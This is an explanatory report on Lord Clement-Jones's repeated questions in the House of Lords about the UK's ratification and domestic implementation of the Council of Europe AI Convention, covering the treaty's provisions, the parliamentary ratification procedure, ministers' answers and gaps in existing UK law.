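# Lord Clement-Jones and UK ratification of the Council of Europe AI Convention

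## What did the UK sign in 2024, and what would ratification add?

Tim Clement-Jones speaks for the Liberal Democrats on science, innovation and technology in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. He has repeatedly asked ministers when the UK will ratify the treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) that it signed in September 2024, and how it will implement the treaty at home. He has held his present post since February 2023 and chaired the Lords AI committee in 2017–18, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page. He has also co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI. He has a professional interest in the subject as a consultant since 2018 to DLA Piper, the law firm whose London office he once managed, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones* page. He declared that work before asking about the treaty on 3 February 2026, according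 to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

The treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including the UK. It is based in Strasbourg and is not part of the European Union (EU). Its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950, is legally separate from the AI Convention. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's official Explanatory Report (2024). The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

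Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary, signed the treaty for the UK in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. In its press release, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), the government said that after ratification "existing laws and measures will be enhanced". The Ministry of Justice's one example, reported by the Law Gazette, was that parts of the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on harmful internet content, would deal better with AI that uses biased data and produces unfair results. The ministry gave no date for these changes.

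### What the treaty requires

The Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has 36 articles. The treaty's aim, set out in Article 1, is for activities at every stage of an AI system's life to be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties fall on the Parties, meaning the states and organisations that have ratified the treaty, and companies have obligations only through the rules their governments make. The treaty does not create new human rights. The Council of Europe's commentary describes it as a way of making existing rights effective where AI is used, and gives everyday examples such as welfare benefits, credit decisions, recruitment, asylum and policing.

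Article 8 obliges each Party to have transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk, including for identifying AI-generated content. Article 9 also requires each Party to ensure accountability and responsibility for harm that AI causes to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 14, on remedies, is more concrete. Suppose a public body turns down a claim for benefits largely because of an AI system's output. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the claimant. The information must be enough for the claimant to contest the decision, and the claimant must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. However, a Party owes remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already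 require them, and in keeping with its own legal system. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects, and a softer duty to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

Article 16 requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must operate repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after any significant modification. The treaty does not itself ban any particular use of AI, but Article 16(4) requires governments to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

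Much of this wording is deliberately loose. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the Council of Europe's commentary, a Party may comply by passing new law or relying on existing law. Administrative measures and official guidance can also count. The commentary is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is the best evidence of what the negotiating states thought they were agreeing to. On that reading, two countries with very different AI laws could both comply.

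Article 3 of the treaty excludes national defence altogether. A Party also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the commentary, the treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when their intended use is unrelated to national security. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

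The AI Convention has lighter supervision than the ECHR. Individuals can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights under the ECHR, but the AI Convention has no court. Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate at least one domestic oversight mechanism that is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of the Parties' own representatives, within two years of becoming a Party and periodically after that. Under Article 23, the Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. Article 29 leaves Parties to settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means.

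### Public bodies and private companies

The hardest bargaining over scope left its mark on Article 3, which treats the public and private sectors differently.

Each Party must apply the treaty to what public authorities do with AI and to what private actors do with it on their behalf. The commentary interprets "public authority" broadly, down to municipal level, and includes companies that provide public services under contract. A software firm running a fraud-detection system for a government department would therefore be covered, but this part of the rule would not apply to the same firm's sales to a supermarket.

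For all other private activity, each Party must still "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It must state how it will do so in a formal declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, choosing either to apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors or to take "other appropriate measures". These other measures need not include legislation. According to the commentary, they can be administrative or even voluntary, though the drafters expect the approach of Parties that choose this option to develop over time. A Party may amend its declaration at any time.

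Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, told the Lords that this choice was there "at the insistence of the United States" (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 15th October 2024*, 2024). Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also links the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the context in which states negotiated it.

A state may file the declaration when it signs or when it ratifies. Norway and Ukraine filed theirs on signing, and the EU on ratifying. The UK has not yet filed one. To ratify, the government would have to declare whether it would extend the treaty's rules to private companies or rely on other measures.

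### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state that signs a treaty endorses its text but does not yet take on its duties. It agrees to be bound later, when it ratifies. Under Article 30 of the AI Convention, a state ratifies by depositing a formal instrument with the Secretary General.

Even then, the duties do not apply until the treaty enters into force, which depends on other countries. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027 and the member-state condition was met, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

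That threshold is some way off. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The UK's entry showed only its signature. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), published for the September anniversary, gave the same totals. Fifteen of the signatories are members of the Council of Europe, including the UK. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) wrongly lists the UK as having ratified and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force.

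The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five needed for the treaty to enter into force but not towards the three that must come from member states. If the UK ratified next, it would be the second of the five and the first of the three. That would do more to bring the treaty into force than the EU's ratification did, but the treaty would not yet bind anyone. Ratification would also secure the UK a place in the Conference of the Parties, which is open only to Parties and must adopt its rules of procedure within twelve months of entry into force.

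### The route through Parliament

Ministers must normally put the treaty before Parliament before they can ratify it. Part 2 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* (2010) sets out the procedure, which replaced the Ponsonby Rule, a constitutional practice dating from 1924, as the government explained in Parallel Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (Ratification of Treaties)* (2010).

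A minister lays a copy of the treaty before both Houses, with an explanatory memorandum giving the reasons for ratifying. The Commons and the Lords then have 21 sitting days to object, counting only days when both sit. If neither House resolves against ratification in that time, the government may ratify, even if Parliament has not voted on the treaty.

If the Commons objects, the minister can lay a statement explaining why the UK should ratify anyway, which starts another 21 sitting days in which the Commons can object again. By objecting each time, the Commons can block ratification indefinitely. If only the Lords objects, the minister can ratify after laying a statement of reasons, so Clement-Jones's own House cannot block ratification. In exceptional cases, ministers can ratify without going through these steps first, but not once either House has voted against ratification.

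The Act does not help a peer who wants the government to move faster. It sets no deadline for laying a treaty before Parliament after signature, and a minister decides when the 21 days begin. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords in October 2024 that the government would bring the AI Convention forward "in the usual way" and lay it before Parliament, but that this would not happen overnight.

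There is no sign that ministers have laid it since, though the evidence is patchy. Tweaty Twacker, an automated list of treaties laid before Parliament, shows thirteen entries between 23 October 2025 and 27 January 2026, none of them the AI Convention. It is also missing from UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, whose newest item dates from November 2025. Neither list can show whether ministers laid it later in 2026. Still, Clement-Jones asked in the Lords for a ratification date on 23 June 2026, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the October treaty record shows that the UK had not completed the process.

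Long gaps are not unusual. The Lanzarote Convention on the sexual exploitation and abuse of children, another Council of Europe treaty, dates from October 2007, but the Home Office laid it before Parliament on 12 April 2018, according to Tweaty Twacker. A 2012 international agreement on fishing vessel safety reached Parliament in November 2025. Two years is short by comparison, which gives ministers some defence, though it offers little reassurance to anyone concerned about how quickly AI is changing.

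The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI policy when the UK signed the AI Convention. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the department and moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, to the Cabinet Office. The government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention the Convention.

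Ratification would not by itself change the law inside the UK. Ministers make treaties, but only Parliament can make or change statute. If treaties took effect in the courts on ratification, ministers could change the law without an Act. The UK ratified the ECHR in 1951, for example, but people could not enforce its rights directly in British courts until the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force in October 2000. Similarly, UK courts could enforce the AI Convention's principles only once domestic law had implemented them, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *UK signs first treaty on AI and human rights* points out. No new Act is necessary where existing law already meets a duty, but if the law falls short, a government that ratified before legislating would risk being in breach from the day the treaty took effect for the UK.

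## What has Clement-Jones asked, and what have ministers answered?

Clement-Jones has raised the AI Convention with ministers in the House of Lords at least three times, each time during a discussion of a broader subject. These were the anniversary of the ECHR in March 2025, superintelligent AI in February 2026 and the global governance of AI in June 2026. In both 2026 exchanges he asked about the treaty in a follow-up question at Lords question time. One peer tables the original question in advance, but the minister hears the follow-up questions for the first time in the chamber. A reply with little detail may therefore mean that the government has no plan, or that the minister had no briefing on the point.

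### October 2024: the government's first position

Ministers first set out their position in answer to other peers, within six weeks of the UK signing the treaty. On 15 October 2024 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti asked for the government's view of the treaty's value and of progress towards its aims. Clement-Jones does not appear in the transcript, which Parallel Parliament reproduces from Hansard, Parliament's official record.

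Lord Vallance, then the science minister, replied that the treaty and the UK's existing legal framework would together "enhance the protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law". When Chakrabarti suggested that such concepts were far from red tape, Vallance answered that the treaty introduced no new human rights and that the UK could carry it out without new red tape. Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate, a Conservative peer, asked about the right balance in regulating AI, and Vallance said the priority was to have some guidelines without restrictions.

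Earl Russell asked the Liberal Democrats' question that day, which was whether the government would implement the treaty through the AI Bill that Labour had promised in its manifesto. In reply, Vallance spoke of bringing the treaty forward "in the usual way", which he said would give "a chance for wide consultation and consideration in Committee". He said the AI Bill was "a different proposition".

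Vallance did not explain the difference to Russell, but his later answer to Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, helps explain it. Vallance said an AI Act would apply only to the limited number of companies at the very forefront of AI. A law that narrow could not have implemented most of the treaty, whose firmest duties concern what public bodies do with AI. He had therefore set aside the most obvious bill for implementing the treaty without naming another, and he gave no date for ratification.

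### March 2025: a request for a plan

On 20 March 2025 the Lords debated the 75th anniversary of the ECHR, and Clement-Jones devoted his whole speech to the AI Convention. He argued that the newer treaty extends the ECHR's protections to cover AI systems' decisions that affect people's privacy, liberty and dignity, and does not replace the ECHR. But he said that "a framework is only as good as its implementation" and asked the government what its plan was. The full text is in Hansard's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025).

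He asked how ministers would amend existing UK law to match the treaty, and what extra powers and resources they would give to regulators. He also asked how they would monitor the effect of AI systems on vulnerable groups. He ended by urging the government to present "a comprehensive implementation plan". He asked when the UK would ratify only in the two later exchanges, where it was his opening question.

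Clement-Jones had a reason to expect changes in the law. He quoted *Responding to human rights judgments*, the Ministry of Justice's annual report to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. In the report, published two months earlier in November 2024, the ministry wrote that the "existing laws and measures" protecting human rights against AI "will be enhanced" after the UK ratifies the treaty and brings it into effect. The government had used almost the same sentence, without the words about human rights, in *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence*, published on the day of signing.

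It is unclear what "enhanced" commits the government to. Clement-Jones took it to mean that ministers would amend the law, which is the natural reading of a sentence about existing laws. That reading fits another line in the September press release, in which the government promised to work with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities to implement the treaty's "new requirements".

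Other ministers, however, used similar language about the treaty itself. In the same press release Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that once in force it would "further enhance protections" for human rights and the rule of law. In January 2025 a Treasury minister wrote in the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance* that the treaty would "operate alongside our existing legal framework to reinforce protections". On this looser reading, the treaty adds protection without requiring Parliament to change any statute. The ministry did not settle the matter in its November report, where it named no law it expected to change.

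Baroness Chapman of Darlington, a Foreign Office minister, closed the debate. According to Hansard, she said that Clement-Jones had invited her to talk about AI regulation and "will forgive me if I do not". She added that she was sure "a DSIT Minister will be along very shortly" and would be happy to take his questions.

So he got no answer on the law, the regulators or the monitoring. Chapman had some excuse, since AI was not her department's subject and she had a long debate on the ECHR to answer. But that debate was about a Council of Europe treaty, and Clement-Jones had asked how the UK would carry out another one, not about AI regulation in general. He had also quoted the Ministry of Justice. A Justice Secretary had signed the AI treaty, DSIT led on the policy and the Foreign Office was answering the debate, which made it easy for each minister to pass the question on.

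The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025), the next edition of its annual report, was published that December and did not mention the AI Convention in its section on wider human rights developments. The section did cover a newer Council of Europe treaty, on protecting the legal profession, which the UK had signed on 14 May 2025. The ministry wrote that work was "underway for the UK to ratify" that treaty.

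The omission is weak evidence by itself, because the ministry had covered the AI Convention's signing a year earlier and may have had nothing new to report. Still, the sentence about the lawyers' treaty shows that one sentence would be enough to reassure Parliament that officials are working towards ratification. No minister gave Clement-Jones such an assurance about the AI Convention in any of the three exchanges.

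### February 2026: a request for a date

A minister's praise for the treaty prompted the next exchange that searches have found, more than ten months later. On 29 January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister at DSIT, closed a Lords debate on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she listed the AI Convention among the international initiatives that the UK had helped to shape, and described it as seeking "a clear international baseline that grounds AI in our shared values". She did not mention that the UK had yet to ratify it.

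Clement-Jones had not raised the treaty either when he spoke earlier in the same debate. He had called for international limits on superintelligence and complained that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft of its promised AI legislation.

He returned to Lloyd's remark five days later, on 3 February, in a follow-up to a question from Baroness Berger, a Labour peer. She had asked the government when it expected superintelligence to arrive and how it would affect the UK. Clement-Jones quoted Lloyd's description of the treaty and added, "Fine words, my Lords." He said the treaty would place binding duties on the UK, including specific ones on risk management, transparency, accountability and remedies. He asked when the UK would ratify it and what plans the government was making to implement it.

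According to Hansard (2026), Lord Leong, a government whip, replied that AI risks "do not respect national borders" and that the UK worked with several international bodies, including the G7, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. He said the UK was championing international safety standards and promoting transparency in these forums and in bilateral partnerships. He did not mention the treaty, give a date or plan for ratifying it, or acknowledge that ratification was still to come.

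Leong answered neither of Clement-Jones's two direct questions, but this is weak evidence of government policy, because he treated other precise questions that afternoon in much the same way. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, asked whether DSIT should set up an expert commission on progress towards superintelligence, and Leong described the AI Security Institute's testing of models. Viscount Colville of Culross, also a crossbencher, asked whether ministers might copy a Californian rule requiring AI developers to publish risk assessments, and Leong talked about investment and skills programmes. His answer to Clement-Jones suggests that he was keeping to general lines more than hiding something about the treaty.

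Another peer, Lord Holmes of Richmond, got a fuller answer to a written question. Baroness Lloyd replied to him on 9 March 2026, twelve days after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Her reply, in UK Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), starts from the position that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act 1998. She wrote that people can uphold those rights in UK courts, which interpret them flexibly enough to keep up with new technology.

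Lloyd then said that the UK will implement the treaty, a commitment Leong had not made. According to the text from UK Parliament, the government would do so in a "proportionate, innovation-friendly way", relying on the existing human rights framework and on sector-led regulation, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. This is the clearest statement of intent in any of these answers, but it falls short of the 2024 promise, when ministers spoke of enhancing existing laws. Lloyd spoke of using the existing framework, and she set no date.

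### June 2026: a third attempt

On 4 June, in a debate on the AI Regulation Bill recorded in Hansard's *Digital Safety* (2026), Clement-Jones criticised the government's record on AI law, calling binding regulation "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". His next question about the treaty showed the same frustration and asked about more than dates and plans.

On 23 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd opened her answer to a question on the global governance of AI by listing the UK's international work on AI. She mentioned bilateral programmes, the series of AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and partnerships with other countries' AI security institutes, but her list did not include the Council of Europe. Westminster Brief has the exchange from Hansard.

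Clement-Jones pointed out that the UK had signed the AI Convention nearly two years earlier. He asked when the government intended to ratify the treaty and what steps it would take to implement it, given its statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced". He also asked whether it was time for the UK to champion binding international obligations on AI, rather than continue to rely on voluntary commitments that he said had "clearly failed" to hold governments or developers to account.

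Lloyd replied that the treaty "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations". She said states had "broad discretion" over how to implement it and could do so through sector-led regulation. That suited the government's largely sector-based approach and its mission to highlight the benefits of AI for working people.

This was the first time in the three exchanges that a minister had discussed the treaty itself with him, and the first time he had put the question to a DSIT minister. Chapman had told him fifteen months earlier that a DSIT minister would be along very shortly. However, Lloyd did not give even an approximate date for ratification or say what was holding it up.

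The minister perhaps half answered his question about implementation. Her reference to sector-led regulation, read together with her written answer in March, suggests that ministers expect to implement the treaty mostly through existing regulators and do not plan a general AI law for the purpose. But she described the choices that the treaty leaves to any state without saying which the UK would make. She named no regulator that would receive new powers and no law that would change, and she did not explain the promise of enhancement that Clement-Jones had quoted back to her.

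Her point about human rights obligations was accurate, and Vallance had said much the same in October 2024, but it did not answer Clement-Jones's question. He had asked what the government would do to carry out its duties under the treaty, and had not suggested that the treaty creates new rights. His question still needed an answer because a treaty can give governments new duties without creating new rights.

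Lloyd also did not say whether the UK should champion binding obligations. A few minutes later, Lord Patel suggested that countries were more likely to agree on international regulation if they based it on levels of risk. Lloyd replied that the best approach was to keep working through multilateral forums and bilateral partners, so that countries could share standards and be "agile and nimble" as the technology developed. That sounds like a preference for cooperation over new binding rules, although she did not reject binding rules outright.

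### Since June 2026

Searches have found no exchange after 23 June in which Clement-Jones raised the treaty. The opening lines of his Lords contributions from then until 8 September 2026, as recorded by UK Parliament, include no question about it. On 16 July he asked about domestic rules, specifically whether the UK would follow Australia in adopting mandatory standards for AI. The minister again defended a context-specific approach.

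Searches have found no written question from him on the treaty either. If he has not tabled one, that is a little surprising, because a written question would let him ask only about ratification and give officials time to prepare the answer. Ministers can evade written questions too, but they would find it harder to justify answering one about ratification with a reply about the G7.

Ministers may have said more about ratification in a written answer than they have in the chamber. According to Westminster Brief, a peer in the 16 July session thanked the minister for her response to a written question of 8 July about the government's international work, including on the Council of Europe's AI framework. The peer's declared interests suggest this was Lord Holmes. Searches did not find the response.

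Vallance, the minister who first undertook to bring the treaty before Parliament, has also resigned, and DSIT, the department to which Chapman referred Clement-Jones, has been abolished. On 21 July, in an exchange about the abolition, Clement-Jones told the Lords that he regretted Vallance's resignation.

| Date | Question | Minister's answer | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Baroness Chakrabarti: what are the treaty's value and progress? Earl Russell: will the AI Bill implement it? | Lord Vallance: the treaty will come forward "in the usual way", not overnight; the AI Bill is "a different proposition" | The date, and which laws or measures would implement the treaty |
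| 20 March 2025 | Clement-Jones: how will the government amend the law, equip regulators and monitor effects on vulnerable groups? | Baroness Chapman: a DSIT minister will take his questions | Everything he asked |
| 3 February 2026 | Clement-Jones: when will the UK ratify, and what are the plans for implementation? | Lord Leong: the UK works through the G7, the Council of Europe and other forums | The date and the plans |
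| 23 June 2026 | Clement-Jones: when will the UK ratify, what steps will implement the treaty, and should the UK champion binding obligations? | Baroness Lloyd: the treaty is flexible, creates no new human rights obligations and allows sector-led regulation | The date, the specific steps and the UK's position on binding obligations |

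## What would the UK have to change, and why has it not ratified?

The fullest explanation found for the delay came from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister responsible for AI, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether anything prevented the UK from ratifying the AI Convention, which it had signed about 18 months earlier. Narayan replied that the treaty was largely about making countries comply with their existing human rights regimes when AI is involved. He saw "no significant obstacles" to putting it into effect, but said its sweeping scope made the necessary work "pretty extensive". The quotations come from a transcript that neither he nor the committee's members had yet had the chance to correct.

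Swayne then asked how the government would meet the treaty's duty regarding private companies that do no work for the state. Narayan said officials were still working out how to fit the UK's commitments to existing law and a "primarily sector-led" system of regulation. It was "still an open question" whether the UK would extend the treaty's reach in the way Swayne described.

These answers are hard to reconcile. A treaty that mostly restates duties the UK already meets should not take long to implement, so if it needs an extensive programme of work, officials must expect to change, or at least check, a good deal of law and practice. The extra work most likely concerns private companies, since their treatment was the only issue Narayan described as undecided. He gave no timetable and named no law that might change.

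Later in the session Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of that kind. He said the government looked for gaps one harm at a time, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same. It is hard to see how ministers can be confident that existing law meets the treaty's duties if nobody has compared the two. Officials may have compared them privately, but searches have found no published comparison.

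The one gap Narayan described was that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act. The government had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to cover them. These powers do not fulfil the Ministry of Justice's 2024 promise about the same Act, reported by the Law Gazette, because that promise concerned biased data and unfair results, not harmful content.

### How far existing law goes

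Ministers' case is strongest for public bodies, because the Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities to respect ECHR rights whether an official or a machine makes the decision. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, told Narayan that this left a potential gap for private organisations. The Act covers some private bodies that carry out public functions, but not ordinary commercial activity.

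Narayan answered that private bodies, and employers in particular, must comply with equality law. DSIT had told the committee in writing that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". This is a real protection, since an employer cannot escape a discrimination claim by blaming its software. But equality law offers little to someone whose privacy an AI system has invaded, or whom it has treated unfairly for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

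People also have to find out that something has gone wrong. Lord Murray of Blidworth reminded Narayan of an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to identify possible benefit fraud. In 2024 it turned out to produce discriminatory results. Murray said the government learned of the problem only because campaign groups had challenged the system. The department already had a legal duty to consider equality, but it seems to have lacked a reliable way to find the fault early, which is the purpose of the treaty's rules on risk.

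Data protection law comes closest to the treaty's safeguards for individuals. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations must tell people about significant decisions made entirely by machines, and people can contest those decisions and ask for a human to intervene. Chakrabarti objected that the Act had removed most of the earlier restrictions on automated decisions, except where they involve the most sensitive data. Narayan replied that the important protections remained. Murray asked how they were monitored in practice, and Narayan said the question was outside his area and promised to write to the committee.

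The word "alone" limits these safeguards. If an official glances at a machine's recommendation and approves it, an organisation may say that a human made the decision. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights later called for clearer law on this point, because a human's mere presence in the process does not make their involvement meaningful.

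The widest gap is in assessing AI before anyone uses it. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, but the UK has no general duty to assess what an AI system might do to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Narayan told the committee that most regulators check compliance after release. The AI Security Institute tests some leading models before release, but developers cooperate voluntarily. Computer Weekly reported from the committee's session with regulators on 4 February 2026 that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it. According to Chakrabarti, the three regulators who gave evidence that day said they could not forbid a new AI product.

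The treaty does not require governments to approve AI products in advance, so lacking that power would not itself put the UK in breach. But Article 16 does require measures to assess and reduce risks repeatedly over a system's life. To ratify on the basis of existing law, ministers would have to show that these regulators' rules together meet this requirement. New guidance could fill some of the gaps, since the treaty does not require legislation.

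Murray also asked whether the UK already provided the remedies the treaty requires. Narayan listed several routes, including claims in contract and negligence, complaints to the Information Commissioner and employment law. He admitted that some worked much better than others, and he worried that regulators might not keep up if AI multiplied harms. Murray suggested the light on the ministerial dashboard was "blinking yellow rather than green". Narayan agreed that the government needed to watch the issue closely.

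### Police facial recognition and private hiring

In October 2024 Lord Browne of Ladyton asked how the treaty would affect private firms that supply facial recognition software, which he called "much flawed", to the Home Office and the police. He thought governments could choose how to apply the treaty even to companies working at the state's request. Lord Vallance replied that it applied to the public sector and to "the public sector when using the private sector" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Vallance was right, because Article 3 gives governments a choice only over other private activity, but he did not say what would change for the firms.

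Suppose a police force uses a company's software to compare faces in a shopping street with a list of wanted people, and officers stop the wrong person. The treaty would cover the force's use of the system, whoever wrote the software, and the company's work if the company ran the system for the police. If the company only sold the force a finished product, it would be less clear whether the treaty covered the company's work, because it might not have been acting for the police when it designed the software. The force would still need enough information from the company to assess the risks and explain the mistake.

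Existing law already does much of this. A police force must comply with the Human Rights Act, equality law and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The law was enforceable, but a member of the public, backed by a campaign group, had to bring the case. To be more confident of meeting the treaty's duties, the UK could require police forces to test facial recognition systems before use, keep records and give people who are wrongly stopped the information they need to complain. It would also have to consider whether any uses of the technology call for a ban or moratorium.

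Suppose a supermarket uses an AI tool to sift job applications and the tool rejects someone unfairly. No public authority is involved. The applicant may have a discrimination claim, or data protection rights if no human played a meaningful part in the decision, but can act on these only if they learn what happened. The peer who opened a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 said young people were missing out on shortlists "without even knowing that it is AI" that rejected them (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

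What the treaty would add for this applicant depends on the declaration that the UK must make about private companies. Three signatories have already made theirs, and the Dutch government's treaty database gives the texts:

- **The EU** will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through its AI Act, with other EU law also contributing.
- **Norway** will apply the same principles and obligations to private companies, and its one-sentence declaration names no law for doing so.
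- **Ukraine** will take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose, and does not say what they are.

The UK cannot copy the EU's declaration, because it has no general AI law to rely on. If it followed Norway, it would promise to apply the treaty's rules on transparency, risk and remedies to private companies such as supermarkets, and would then need domestic rules to keep that promise. Ukraine's approach would leave the most room for existing regulators and guidance, and seems closest to the sector-led approach that Baroness Lloyd described in June 2026, but the UK would still have to address the risks from private AI.

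### The promised AI Bill

Much of the public argument about AI law in the UK is about a proposed AI bill rather than the convention. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). It later hoped to begin a consultation on the bill by the end of 2025, but in November 2025 it refused to give a date. It has not yet introduced a bill.

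That delay does not explain why the UK has not ratified, because Vallance had separated the AI Bill from the treaty in October 2024. Ministers could ratify the treaty without the bill, and might still be unready to ratify after passing it.

Clement-Jones has tried to legislate on matters much closer to the treaty. In September 2024, the month the UK signed, he introduced a private member's bill on algorithmic and automated decisions by public authorities. It would have required authorities to assess the impact of such systems before using them, giving the UK a clearer way to meet the treaty's duties on risk in the public sector. In July 2025 he proposed an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill that would have required employers, including private ones, to assess AI in the workplace. Neither proposal became law, and neither would have implemented the whole treaty, but together they suggest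 what he had in mind when he asked ministers how they would amend UK law.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has since proposed a much larger law. It had planned from the start to ask "how much difference" the treaty would make, according to draft terms of reference that its chair read out at its first evidence session in July 2025. In its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and said that people harmed by AI would not always get redress. It recommended an AI Bill with duties that increase with risk, prior approval for high-risk systems, bans on some uses and a single independent regulator. According to Rijo, the committee wants that bill to give full effect to the AI Convention.

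The committee was therefore asking for considerably more than ratification requires. The treaty does not oblige the UK to create a single AI regulator or to approve systems in advance. Ministers have already delayed a far narrower AI bill for more than two years, so ratification could take even longer if it had to wait for the committee's broader law. But a broad law would settle most of the doubts about whether the UK met the treaty's duties, particularly for private companies.

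The government missed its 14 November 2026 deadline to respond. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, campaigners and researchers complained to the Prime Minister that no response had appeared. They called for a bill that would, among other things, ratify the treaty, although ministers can ratify without one. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed "with no commitments". Searches have found no change in the government's position on the treaty since Lloyd's answer in June. However, Narayan has had more influence over that position since July, when he became Minister of State for AI with the right to attend Cabinet.

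Another committee has since added to the pressure for an AI law, though on different grounds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the regulation of the most advanced AI, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models and stop dangerous ones. Most of these are matters for the AI Bill that Labour first promised to address, but the list also includes liability and redress, where the committee's concerns overlap with the treaty's provisions.

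### Should the UK ratify soon?

Clement-Jones argues for ratification mainly because the treaty would place binding duties on the UK, whereas he believes voluntary commitments on AI have failed. Parliament and campaigners could judge the government against those duties, and a later government would find it harder to weaken protections quietly. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, also urged prompt ratification when it wrote to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2025. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* paired this with a call for a flexible framework that applies across sectors, so ECNL evidently did not think ratification alone would be enough.

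Ratifying early could also give the UK more influence. It might encourage other states, none of which had ratified by October 2026, to do the same, and it would give the UK a say from the beginning in how the Parties interpret the treaty. This might appeal to ministers who often speak of British leadership on AI safety.

The best argument for waiting is that a government should know how it will meet a duty before accepting it. This concern is less pressing because the treaty still needs four more ratifications to enter into force. The UK would probably have some time to finish its preparations after ratifying, though it could not be sure how much.

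Vallance's and Lloyd's answers show that ministers also worry about the burden on business. Testing a hiring tool and keeping records about it would cost money, particularly for small firms. But this argument is hard to reconcile with ministers' claims that the treaty is flexible and that existing regulators can carry it out. If the treaty lets the UK choose cheap and simple measures, cost is a weaker reason to delay.

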